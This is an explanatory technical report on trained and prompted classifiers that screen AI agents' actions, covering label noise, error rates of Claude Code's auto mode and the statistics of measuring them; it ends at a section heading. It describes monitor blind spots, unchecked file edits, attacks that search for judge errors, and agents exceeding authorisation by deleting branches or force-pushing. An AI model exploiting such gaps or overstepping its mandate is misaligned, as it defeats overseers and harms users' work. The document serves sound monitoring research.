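# Reliability of trained classifiers that screen AI actions: noisy labels, distribution shift and inherited errors

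## How a classifier that screens AI actions is built and where it can fail

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools, for example by running shell commands, editing files or sending web requests. Each step that affects something outside the agent is an *action*. Agents produce actions faster than people can check them, so developers place a *runtime monitor* between the agent and the systems it touches. The monitor is software that checks actions while the agent works and can block or flag them. It checks them with a *classifier*, a model that gives each action a score or a yes/no verdict.

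Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical case. A user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a codebase in which programmers make separate changes. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A classifier has to decide whether to block the command before it runs, and it can't decide from the command alone, since the same deletion would be harmless if the user had specifically asked for it. Anthropic wants the command in this case blocked because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

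In the older arrangement, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests and, after enough of them, stopped paying close attention. Classifiers are now taking over the job. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 the mode in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user had become the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

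### Three kinds of classifier

The easiest classifier to set up is a *prompted* one, a general-purpose language model that reads text and follows written instructions on what to block. Anthropic's version receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot sway the verdict with a persuasive justification. The developer needs no labelled examples and can change the policy by rewriting the instructions. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, note that monitors of AI agents are typically of this kind. They are expensive to use because every verdict requires running a large model, and the run is longer if the model writes out its reasoning first. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, warn that a monitor about as capable as the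 model it watches could double the cost.

A developer can instead take a small language model and adjust its weights on labelled examples until its outputs match the labels. A classifier built this way is "trained" rather than "prompted". A small fine-tuned model still reads text, but it answers quickly. The guard model in *ToolSafe* (2026) was trained to check each tool call before it runs, and AGrail, a rival that is itself an agent, took about eight times as long per check.

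Whether the small model loses accuracy depends on how many tasks the operator wants handled automatically. The *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a small text model, with a prompted Claude Haiku. Both models decided which permissions an agent should get for a task, so they screened tasks rather than actions. RoBERTa withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and Haiku did so in 11%. But if the operator accepted having fewer than 84% of tasks handled automatically, some setting of RoBERTa did at least as well as Haiku on availability and left less risk.

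The third kind, the *probe*, does not read text at all. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, the activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers from the very model it monitors. In its simplest form it computes

score = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the list of activations, w a list of weights, b a constant and σ a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets only w and b. The monitored model has already computed x for its own purposes, which leaves the probe with a single multiplication and sum to add. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, work out the difference for Google's Gemma 3 models: a probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the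 separate 4-billion-parameter version as a classifier needs about 8 billion. That is a ratio of roughly 1 to 21,000.

How much accuracy a probe loses is less settled. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes did only as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Kramár and colleagues did better with more elaborate probes, whose weighted error of 2.5% was close to the 2.0% of a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both teams screened text exchanged between users and models. Cunningham's team looked for attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and Kramár's looked for requests for help with hacking. A probe for actions would resemble the proposal in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which reads the model's activations just before a tool call, estimates how risky the call will be and uses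 the estimate to allow the call, send it for review or block it. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals.

Computing cost largely determines which of these classifiers can screen everything. Anthropic reports that its earlier fine-tuned classifiers for chat text raised computing costs by 23.7%, while a newer system, in which a probe does the first check, raises them by about 1%. Monitoring agents seems to cost more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes probes that run at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger models, but still estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. OpenAI also reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring tool use when outside customers use its GPT-6 Astra model.

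Delay also matters because a monitor that finds the deleted branches afterwards can raise an alarm but cannot stop the deletion. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's strong-model monitor for its internal coding agents checked actions after the fact, and that lower latency could eventually allow checks beforehand.

### Where errors enter

Many developers therefore split the work. A strong model, the *judge*, labels a sample of recorded actions offline as harmful or harmless. The developer trains a classifier that needs little compute on those labels and uses it to screen every action, sometimes as the first stage of a *cascade*, in which it passes some cases to a classifier that needs more. Four links connect what an action really is to the verdict it receives, and each can introduce an error.

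The chain starts with the true status of the action. For the branch deletion, this depends on what the user meant and whose work the branches held, and neither is fully recorded. The best available substitute is a *reference set*, a collection of actions that people have labelled independently of the judge. Those people can disagree or lack the deciding fact, and any mistake they make distorts the measurement of every later step.

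The next step is the judge's label, and errors in it are called *label noise*. Some errors are random: the judge labels the deletion harmful on one run and harmless on the next. Others depend only on the true class, so the judge mislabels harmful actions at one rate and harmless actions at another. Errors can also depend on the action itself. For example, a judge might catch deletions that nobody mentioned but pass those for which the user said something vaguely similar. If it consistently misses that kind of harmful action, it has a *blind spot*. Anthropic found this pattern in most of the misses it examined in its own prompted classifier, which identified the danger but accepted insufficient evidence of consent.

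The trained classifier is the third link. Its training rewards agreement with the judge even when the judge is wrong, so it can inherit the judge's errors. It also makes errors of its own, because it is smaller, has seen a limited number of examples and may receive less information. For example, a classifier that reads only the command cannot tell an authorised deletion from an unauthorised one, however good its labels were. Developers often report how well the classifier agrees with the judge, but this doesn't measure the judge's own accuracy, since a classifier that agreed perfectly would repeat all of the judge's misses.

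The last place a classifier can fail is on the live stream of actions. It was trained on recorded actions, but live actions may come from other users, new tools or a newer agent. This difference between training data and live data is called *distribution shift*, or *drift* when it builds up over time in a running system. It can cause a classifier that did well on every earlier test to fail, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

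### Measuring the errors: a worked example

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, a *prevalence* of 0.1%. A judge labels every action. It lets through 17% of the harmful actions, its *false-negative rate* (FNR), and flags 0.4% of the harmless ones, its *false-positive rate* (FPR). Anthropic measured these two rates for Claude Code's auto mode. The other numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

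| | Judge says harmful | Judge says harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |
| Truly harmless | 3,996 | 995,004 | 999,000 |
| Total | 4,826 | 995,174 | 1,000,000 |

The judge's *recall*, the share of harmful actions it catches, is one minus the FNR, or 83%. Its *precision*, the share of flagged actions that are harmful, is 830 out of 4,826, or 17%. (It matches the FNR by coincidence.) Five out of six "harmful" labels are wrong, even though the judge mislabels only one harmless action in 250. There are so many harmless actions that even this small share far outnumbers the 830 correct flags.

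Precision thus depends on prevalence as well as on the judge. With p for the prevalence,

precision = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

If 1% of actions were harmful instead of 0.1%, the same judge with the same error rates would have a precision of 68%. At 0.01%, its precision would be 2%. Precision measured on a test set in which half the examples are harmful is therefore almost no guide to precision in use. Accuracy is no better a guide, because the judge in the example is right on 99.6% of actions, while a judge that called every action harmless would be right on 99.9%.

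If a developer trains on these labels without correcting them, the 3,996 false alarms will make up most of the examples from which the classifier learns what harm is. The 170 misses are only 0.017% of the examples labelled "harmless", so few quality checks would detect them. But they are 17% of all the harmful actions, and if they are mostly of one kind, almost all the training examples of that kind will be labelled "harmless".

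The judge described so far returns only yes or no, but most trained classifiers return a score, and the developer flags any action that scores above a chosen *threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also flags more harmless ones. In the example, each additional 0.1 percentage points of FPR adds 999 false alarms a day. A prompted model can also supply a score. Martin and Roger ask theirs to answer with a single 1 or 0 and use the probability it assigns to the 1 as the score.

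The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a random harmful action scores higher than a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on any threshold. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), Kev-4B, a small decision model that returns probabilities, assessed complete web-agent runs that experts had labelled. When judging whether a run had caused unintended side effects, it never gave a score above 0.425, so at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged nothing and its recall was zero. A lower threshold would raise the recall but leave the AUC at 0.617, which means the scores barely separated the bad runs from the good ones. That AUC is a rough estimate because the test included only 19 bad runs. On needless repetition, the same model reached an AUC of 0.930.

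Even a high AUC can mislead when harm is rare. In the running example, a classifier with an AUC of 0.99 would still rank a harmful action below 9,990 of the day's harmless ones on average. For strong classifiers, Martin and Roger therefore switch to a version of AUC that counts only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the low end. In the example, that range means 999 to 99,900 false alarms a day, and most operators could handle only the lower end.

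### What the evidence covers

There is little published evidence on classifiers that are trained on a judge's labels and then applied to agents' actions. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a shield around tool-using agents relies on a model to label its inputs. The developers first used a prompted GPT-4.1 as the labeller, then trained the much smaller Qwen3-4B on roughly 10,000 of GPT-4.1's labels. Agents completed their tasks about as reliably with either labeller in place. This supports the claim that a cheap model can replace an expensive one, but it doesn't show how many harmful actions both would miss.

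In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a 66-million-parameter classifier on 11,671 labelled tool calls. It took 4 milliseconds per call and flagged 16.35% of the harmless ones. It caught every harmful call in a test, but those harmful calls were all copies of one another.

The rest of the evidence must come from related settings. Anthropic's error rates concern real agent actions, but its classifier was prompted, not trained, so the rates help assess a prompted classifier but provide no information about training one. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on the graded verdicts of a larger classifier, and it performed about as well as one trained on the yes/no labels that came with their synthetic data. However, they screened exchanges between users and a chatbot, where the harm is mostly in the words, while the harm from deleting a branch depends on permissions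 and the server's state. Findings about how errors pass from labels to classifier probably carry over to actions, but the error rates themselves should not be expected to.

Martin and Roger fine-tuned models on transcripts of agents at work. In one experiment, they used no outside labels. The model reasoned its way to a verdict on each example, then trained to give that verdict in a single token without reasoning. After five rounds, it approached the performance of a model trained on the correct labels. This result is encouraging for training on a judge's output, but the model scored whole transcripts, and skill at that level does not reliably transfer to single actions. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a trained guard with 84.8% accuracy on individual steps, reports that an earlier guard, AgentDoG, did better than its untrained base model at judging complete runs but worse at judging steps.

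Companies that already run trained classifiers on agents have published little about how often those classifiers miss misbehaviour. OpenAI's monitoring system uses probes as its first layer, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* says that the company also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes let pass for review. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the same system, explains that the company does this because it is still assessing whether its probes detect kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet identified.

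## Measuring how accurate the labelling judge is

Before training on a judge's labels, a developer needs to know how often those labels are wrong. To find out, the developer writes a policy that defines harm, decides what the judge may read, draws a reference set from recorded actions, has people label it without seeing the judge's verdicts, and compares the two sets of labels. The comparison gives the judge's false negative and false positive rates, preferably for each kind of action separately.

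Small choices in this procedure can change the result a lot. Published FNRs for the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code range from 5.7% to 81%, and much of that gap comes from which actions the testers included.

### Defining harm so that people can label it

Labellers could look for damage, missing authorisation or bad intent, so the developer has to specify which. Suppose an agent deletes a colleague's branch. Labellers can establish the damage by checking whether the work exists elsewhere, and authorisation by comparing the user's request with the branch and its owner. Intent is harder to establish, because the command looks the same whether the agent knew whose branch it was or guessed wrong. The agent's written reasoning sometimes reveals its intent, but an agent that meant harm might write nothing incriminating, leaving labellers to guess. Labels of intent are therefore least reliable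 for agents that mean harm, which are the ones a developer would worry about most.

A runtime monitor mostly doesn't need to know why an agent is taking a dangerous action. Anthropic lists four possible reasons: the agent oversteps while trying to help, it misjudges how far the effects reach, someone has planted instructions in a file or web page it reads, or it pursues a goal of its own. The monitor should block the action in all four cases, so its policy can focus on the action's effects and whether it was permitted.

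Anthropic's default policy has more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review. It also lists exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares, and has rules for interpreting what the user has permitted. For example, "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. Chained commands count as one action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to evaluate what the script does. Human labellers need all of these rules too. If they assessed each command in a chain separately while the judge assessed the whole chain, nobody could match the two sets of labels.

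People can label authorisation consistently when they have the relevant evidence. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents fifty scenarios, each of which places one operation, such as a refund, in four contexts. Two of the contexts permit the operation and two forbid it, for example because someone has withdrawn the permission. Three annotators with security experience labelled all 200 contexts separately. They saw the same policy, request and evidence as the models under test, but not the models' verdicts. They agreed unanimously on 186 contexts, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They then discussed the other 14 and overturned the majority label in 3. Two contexts are still open to dispute under a stricter reading of the rule on who may issue an approval. Agreement on real logs will probably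 be lower, because they may not contain the deciding fact.

Real cases are also more often borderline. Lim and Neo (2026) dealt with this in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, a study of coding agents rather than monitors. They gave prompted judges narrow questions about transcripts, such as whether the agent had done anything to make a locked file writable or to change it by another route. The judges also marked verdicts that were a "tough call". A separate, broader judge gave 1-to-10 scores for how far the agent had gone beyond its mandate and how serious the consequences were.

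Human labellers can use the same scheme, with a yes/no verdict, a mark for borderline cases and a score for severity. The developer can then calculate the judge's error rates with and without the borderline cases. If most of the judge's errors are in cases that people marked as borderline, a clearer policy will probably help more than a better judge.

### Deciding what the judge may read

The classifier in auto mode is a prompted model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version Anthropic described in March 2026. A developer could use the same kind of model as a judge, labelling recorded actions to train a cheaper classifier. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic also withholds tool output because an attacker could plant instructions in it.

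When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool output, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read. With tool calls alone, it had the lowest false-negative rate of any combination, but it blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for.

Without tool output, the classifier can't always tell whether the agent is acting on facts or guesses. For example, if a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent got that ID from a query or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing facts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether the destination of an upload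 is public or private.

A judge that labels old recordings doesn't have to answer before the command runs, so the developer can give it more information, including who owned the job and what happened afterwards. The people who label the reference set should have this information even if the judge doesn't. Otherwise the measurement leaves out errors caused by missing information. In the case of job abc123, labellers who read only the user's message and the command might approve the cancellation just as the judge did, and the judge would appear to be right. Jing and colleagues gave people and models identical evidence, which suits their question of whether a model uses the evidence correctly, but a developer who did the same could undercount the harmful actions that get through.

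### Finding enough harmful actions

In the running example, 1,000 of a day's 1,000,000 actions are harmful, and the judge misses 170 of them. If people label 7,000 actions drawn at random, they can expect to find seven harmful ones, of which the judge will have missed about one. Seven harmful actions are too few to estimate the judge's FNR.

Stratified sampling gets more out of the same 7,000 labels. The developer divides the actions into groups (strata), samples more heavily where harm is likely and then weights the results to undo the imbalance. The judge's own verdict gives one way to divide them. The type of action gives another, since deletions, uses of credentials and uploads to outside servers are riskier than most. Suppose that 20,000 of the actions the judge passed are of these risky types, and that they contain 150 of its 170 misses. (Both numbers are assumptions.)

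| Stratum | Actions | Truly harmful | Labelled by people | Harmful ones found | Each stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 4,826 | 830 | 1,000 | 172 | 4.826 actions |
| Passed, risky type | 20,000 | 150 | 4,000 | 30 | 5 actions |
| Passed, any other type | 975,174 | 20 | 2,000 | 0 | 488 actions |

Each labelled action's weight is the size of its stratum divided by the number labelled in it. The 172 harmful actions found among the flagged ones stand for 172 × 4.826 = 830, and the 30 found among the risky passes stand for 150. The estimated FNR is 150 / (830 + 150), or 15%, which is close to the true figure of 17%. The estimate is based on 30 observed misses instead of one.

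The last row is the weakest part of the estimate. By a common rule of thumb, if *n* random checks find no cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. Here that is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is about 1,460 of the 975,174 actions. The supposedly safe stratum could therefore contain that many further misses, which would raise the FNR to 66%. To bring the limit down to 100 misses, people would have to label about 29,000 actions from this stratum alone. Few developers will do that for each version of a judge. They can instead look for misses through user complaints, incident reports and later damage, and move any type of action that turns up there into the risky stratum.

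Labellers shouldn't know which stratum an action came from, because the stratum would reveal the judge's verdict. The developer should therefore shuffle the strata together before handing out the actions.

### Scoring the verdicts

A judge sometimes returns a verdict that the software can't read, which can distort the measured error rate. Jing and colleagues prompted a small general model, Qwen3.5-9B, to review requested operations and report its findings in a structured form. None of the 80 forbidden operations went through, which looks like an FNR of zero. But the model had correctly refused only 22 of them. The program blocked the other 58 by default because it could not parse the model's output. Only 10 of 80 permitted operations went through. When the researchers forced the output into a fixed format, the model still stopped every forbidden operation in that run and let through 71 of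 the permitted ones. When a judge writes training labels, an unreadable verdict should count as a missing label. Recording it as "harmful" would teach the classifier to flag operations for which the judge has trouble formatting its verdict.

Even a perfect score does not rule out errors. Qwen3.5-27B (a larger prompted model) and GPT-OSS Safeguard (a guard model from OpenAI) were both right on all 160 test cases. By the same rule of thumb, a model with no misses among 80 forbidden operations could still have a true FNR of nearly 4%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the 160 cases come from only 40 scenarios and a model that understands one version of a scenario will probably understand the others. Both models were then tested on 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control software, where the software itself supplies the correct answer. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1%. Safeguard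 wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests, a fault the first test had not revealed.

### The published error rates of Claude Code's auto mode

Most of an agent's actions never reach the classifier in auto mode. Anthropic always allows tools that only read or search. It also allows the agent to edit files inside the project folder, because programmers can review those edits through version control. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside that folder.

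The check has two stages. In the first, the model is instructed to err on the side of blocking and answers yes or no in a single token. If the answer is yes, the same model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it answers. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, 52 overeager actions from real sessions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | FPR, 10,000 real calls | FNR, 52 real overeager actions | FNR, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
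|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged. It releases about 95% of the false alarms and about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught. If a developer labelled the million actions in the running example with the first stage alone, misses would fall from 170 to 66, but false alarms would rise from 3,996 to 84,915.

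Seventeen per cent of 52 is about 9 misses, and so small a count is sensitive to luck. A Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, shows how sensitive. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of cases and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For *p* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, this gives an interval of 9.4% to 29.7%. In the running example, the judge could be missing between 94 and 297 harmful actions a day. Anthropic would need about 600 harmful actions, instead of 52, to narrow the interval to about three percentage points on either side. The FPR is estimated from more data, and 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls give an interval of 0.29% to 0.54%.

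These intervals account only for sampling error, and the way Anthropic gathered the 52 cases may matter as much. The set contains actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which are probably also harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also used the set to tune the first stage, so the classifier may do better on it than on new cases. Apollo Research later avoided this problem by testing auto mode on cases Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic doesn't explain who established that the blocked calls among the 10,000 ordinary ones were harmless, or whether the 10,000 include reads and edits that skip the classifier. If they do, the FPR among actions that the classifier checks is higher than 0.4%.

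The kinds of mistakes the classifier made are more informative than its error rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier misread what the user had consented to. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history on the shared server. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Errors like these come from how the model interprets a certain kind of conversation, so running the same judge again is unlikely to remove them from the labels.

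### Why other tests of auto mode give such different figures

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between auto mode and people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran, even when approved. The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that it let through.

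An FNR of 11% on clearly dangerous commands is roughly consistent with 17% on overeager ones, which are harder to recognise. The interval around the 11% is narrow, 9% to 13%, but it assumes that the commands were all different, and Anthropic doesn't report how many distinct ones the vendor used. Anthropic also reports that among real sessions already flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the sessions and users chose their own mode.

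The tester study also suggests that developers' millions of recorded approvals would be useless as human labels in a reference set, because the testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. They got worse as they went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Labellers who work through thousands of actions may tire in the same way. A developer can check for this by mixing in actions already known to be harmful and counting how many the labellers miss.

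*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test of auto mode, gave a much less favourable result. The researchers wrote 128 requests of the kind people make when they run servers and software: delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services, clear out stored files. Each request makes the user's aim clear, but the agent may act on some targets and not on similar ones nearby. For example, "my stale job for ticket 4812" covers that user's jobs for that ticket and not a colleague's job with nearly the same name. Fixed rules determined which targets each request authorised. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 were unauthorised, and auto mode let 115 of those through, an FNR of 81.0% with an interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. The researchers calculated the interval by resampling whole requests rather than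 single actions, since actions within one session tend to succeed or fail together.

Claude Opus was given the list of authorised targets and labelled whether each action had stayed within it. A person independently checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels lowered the false-negative rate only to 79.6%. This small change understates the uncertainty, because at the same rate of disagreement about 30 of the 253 labels would be disputed. However, the disputed labels concerned edits with no clear target or with an authorised one, so they probably don't undermine the finding that most unauthorised actions got through.

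| Harmful actions tested | Number | FNR of auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overeager actions that staff had refused or flagged | 52 | 17% |
| Unauthorised actions in the stress test that reached the classifier | 91 | 70.3% |
| All unauthorised actions in the stress test | 142 | 81.0% |

The difference between the last two rows is a matter of coverage. The agent made 93 of its 253 changes by editing files inside the project folder, and auto mode allows those without a check. Fifty-one of the 93 were unauthorised, so all 51 count as misses. The overall FNR is the average of the two groups, weighted by the number of unauthorised actions in each:

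(91/142) × 70.3% + (51/142) × 100% = 81.0%

The test environment probably exaggerates this gap. It kept its records of jobs and stored objects in ordinary files inside the project folder, and the agent edited those files when it couldn't find the proper command. In most software projects, such an edit would not cancel a job. But some teams manage their servers through files in the project folder, and the exemption has persisted. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested version 2.1.288 of Claude Code six months later, and edits of this kind again skipped the classifier. If a runtime monitor's verdicts are used as training labels, these actions have no label. The reference set should therefore be drawn from everything the agent does, including actions the monitor never checks.

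The 70.3% reflects harder cases rather than coverage, since the researchers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive tool output, so it often can't determine whose job an action targets. Over all the unauthorised actions, including the file edits that skip the classifier, auto mode missed 94.4% when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it covered a broad range. The researchers take this as a sign that the classifier responds more to the size of an operation than to ownership, but they warn that part of the trend comes from the mix of tasks. They also don't think their figure refutes Anthropic's 17%, since the two come from different workloads.

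Because the mix matters so much, a developer can learn little from a single FNR without a breakdown by kind of action. In the stress test, auto mode missed 53% of the unauthorised job cancellations, 77% of the branch deletions and 93% of the file clean-ups. Clean-ups alone account for 78 of the 115 misses. If the four tasks counted equally, the overall FNR would be 75% instead of 81%. The FPR varied as well. Auto mode blocked 34.8% of the harmless actions in requests that concerned live production systems, compared with 9.2% in low-impact settings, while its FNR fell only from 88.1% in low-impact settings to 74.7% in production. With these figures, a developer could estimate the FNR for their own agents by weighting the rate for each kind of action by its share of those agents' harmful actions.

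### Judges under attack

Anthropic disguised many of the synthetic data leaks it used to test auto mode, but the other tests in the table above involved no deliberate attempt to fool the classifier. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined judges in a setting with attackers. These judges were models trained to recognise harmful text, and rated chatbots' answers rather than agents' actions.

The researchers put 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark to four open-weight models, using five methods that ranged from asking directly to automated searches for wording that gets past a model's safeguards. StrongREJECT, a trained judge, scored all the answers, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. They used a five-point scale that measured how far the model had complied, whether or not its instructions would have worked. The research team labelled 2,370 answers, and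 contractors who had passed a quiz labelled the rest. When the team reviewed 90 of the contractors' labels, it agreed with 95% of them. According to the human labels, only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers (22%) were harmful.

The researchers next ran four other trained judges on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless. One judge correctly labelled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. For another, JailJudge, the AUC on Llama's answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attack methods. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so no choice of threshold could make these scores useful.

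The result applies only to answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged, because people labelled no others. This removed the plain refusals, which any judge would get right, and left the harmless answers that resemble harmful ones. The other judges would surely have done better on the full set. The selection also means that nobody can calculate StrongREJECT's own FNR from this data. The researchers limited the labelling because some attacks produce up to 10,000 answers per request, nearly all harmless, and labelling those would have used up the budget. A small weighted sample of the unflagged answers would still have given a rough FNR.

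The study shows that a judge's accuracy on ordinary material doesn't predict its accuracy when someone searches for its mistakes. One attack generates many answers and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. This inflates the attack's apparent success, because a judge that rates thousands of harmless answers will eventually flag one by mistake. An agent that retries a blocked command in different forms could exploit a judge's misses in a similar way, although the study didn't test this. A reference set for a monitor that may face such behaviour should therefore include repeated and disguised attempts, and the developer should report error rates on those attempts separately.

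The researchers also checked whether a panel of four judges could replace human labels. On several kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous but wrong. A second model may therefore confirm the first one's mistakes, and a classifier trained on their shared verdicts could inherit them.

### Correcting the flagged share for the judge's errors

Once a developer has an FNR and an FPR, they can estimate how many actions are really harmful from the share that the judge flags. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they use a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction. The judge's flags consist of the harmful actions it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake. With *p* for the prevalence, the flagged share *q* is

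q = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

Solving for *p* gives

p = (q − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

In the running example the judge flags 4,826 of 1,000,000 actions, so *q* is 0.4826%. With an FNR of 17% and an FPR of 0.4%, the prevalence is (0.004826 − 0.004) / (1 − 0.17 − 0.004) = 0.000826 / 0.826 = 0.1%, which is the figure the example began with.

In practice the developer only has an estimate of the FPR. If the true FPR is 0.45%, the same flagged share implies a prevalence of 0.000326 / 0.8255, or about 0.04%. This difference of 0.05 percentage points in the FPR cuts the estimated number of harmful actions from 1,000 a day to about 400, and lowers the judge's precision from 17% to 7%.

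Even 10,000 test cases don't measure the FPR precisely enough to give a reliable estimate of prevalence. At the lower end of the interval for Anthropic's measurement, 0.29%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.23%. At the upper end, 0.54%, it gives a negative number, because the judge would be expected to flag more actions by mistake than it flagged in total. The FNR has much less influence. Across its interval, from 9.4% to 29.7%, the estimated prevalence only moves from 0.09% to 0.12%. When harm is rare, nearly all the flags are false alarms, so the estimate depends on a small difference between the flag rate and the FPR.

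The formula also assumes that both error rates are the same in use as in the test. The stress test of auto mode gives reason to doubt that.

A developer who can label some of the flagged actions doesn't need to rely on the FPR in this way. In the stratified sample above, people found 172 harmful actions among 1,000 flagged ones. The judge's precision is therefore 17%, give or take 2.3 percentage points, and it catches between about 720 and 940 harmful actions a day. These estimates come directly from labels on current data, so an error in an older FPR can't affect them. The developer still needs labels from unflagged actions to estimate how many harmful ones the judge missed.

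## Training a classifier on labels that are partly wrong

Whether the judge's labels are good enough to train on depends more on how its errors are distributed than on how many there are. If a judge mislabels 20% of actions at random, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones for every kind of action, and a classifier that sees enough examples can still learn the right rule. If the errors are concentrated in one kind of action, the wrong labels can outnumber the correct ones there, and more data labeled the same way won't help.

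### Three models of label noise

Theorists define the three kinds of label noise by the probability that a label *flips*, meaning that it is the opposite of the truth. Under *random noise*, every label flips with the same probability *e*. Under *class-dependent noise*, labels of harmful actions flip with one probability and labels of harmless actions with another. For a judge, these probabilities are its FNR and FPR. Under *action-dependent noise*, the probability can differ between any two actions, even two harmful ones.

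The judge in the running example misses 17% of harmful actions and flags 0.4% of harmless ones, so its errors can't be random in this sense. They could be class-dependent only if the judge is as likely to miss one harmful action as any other. The strongest guarantees about learning from noisy labels depend on that condition.

### What random errors cost

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, showed that learning remains possible at any random flip rate below 50%. Their strategy is to choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose a rule is wrong about a share *d* of actions. It disagrees with a label when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round, so the share of disagreements is

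d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + d(1 − 2e)

If each label is flipped at random with probability *e*, below 50%, a perfect rule disagrees with a share *e* of the labels, and every other rule disagrees with more. Noise shrinks the perfect rule's lead over a rule that is wrong on a share *d* of examples from *d* to *d*(1 − 2*e*). Chance variation in a sample falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so the developer needs on the order of 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many examples to detect the smaller lead. This is about 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. At 50% the labels are random, so adding more of them doesn't help.

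Angluin and Laird also found that a learner can estimate the flip rate knowing only that it is below one half. But finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels is computationally intractable in general, so developers instead minimise a *loss*, a penalty that grows smoothly as the classifier's score moves away from the label.

### Errors that depend on the true class

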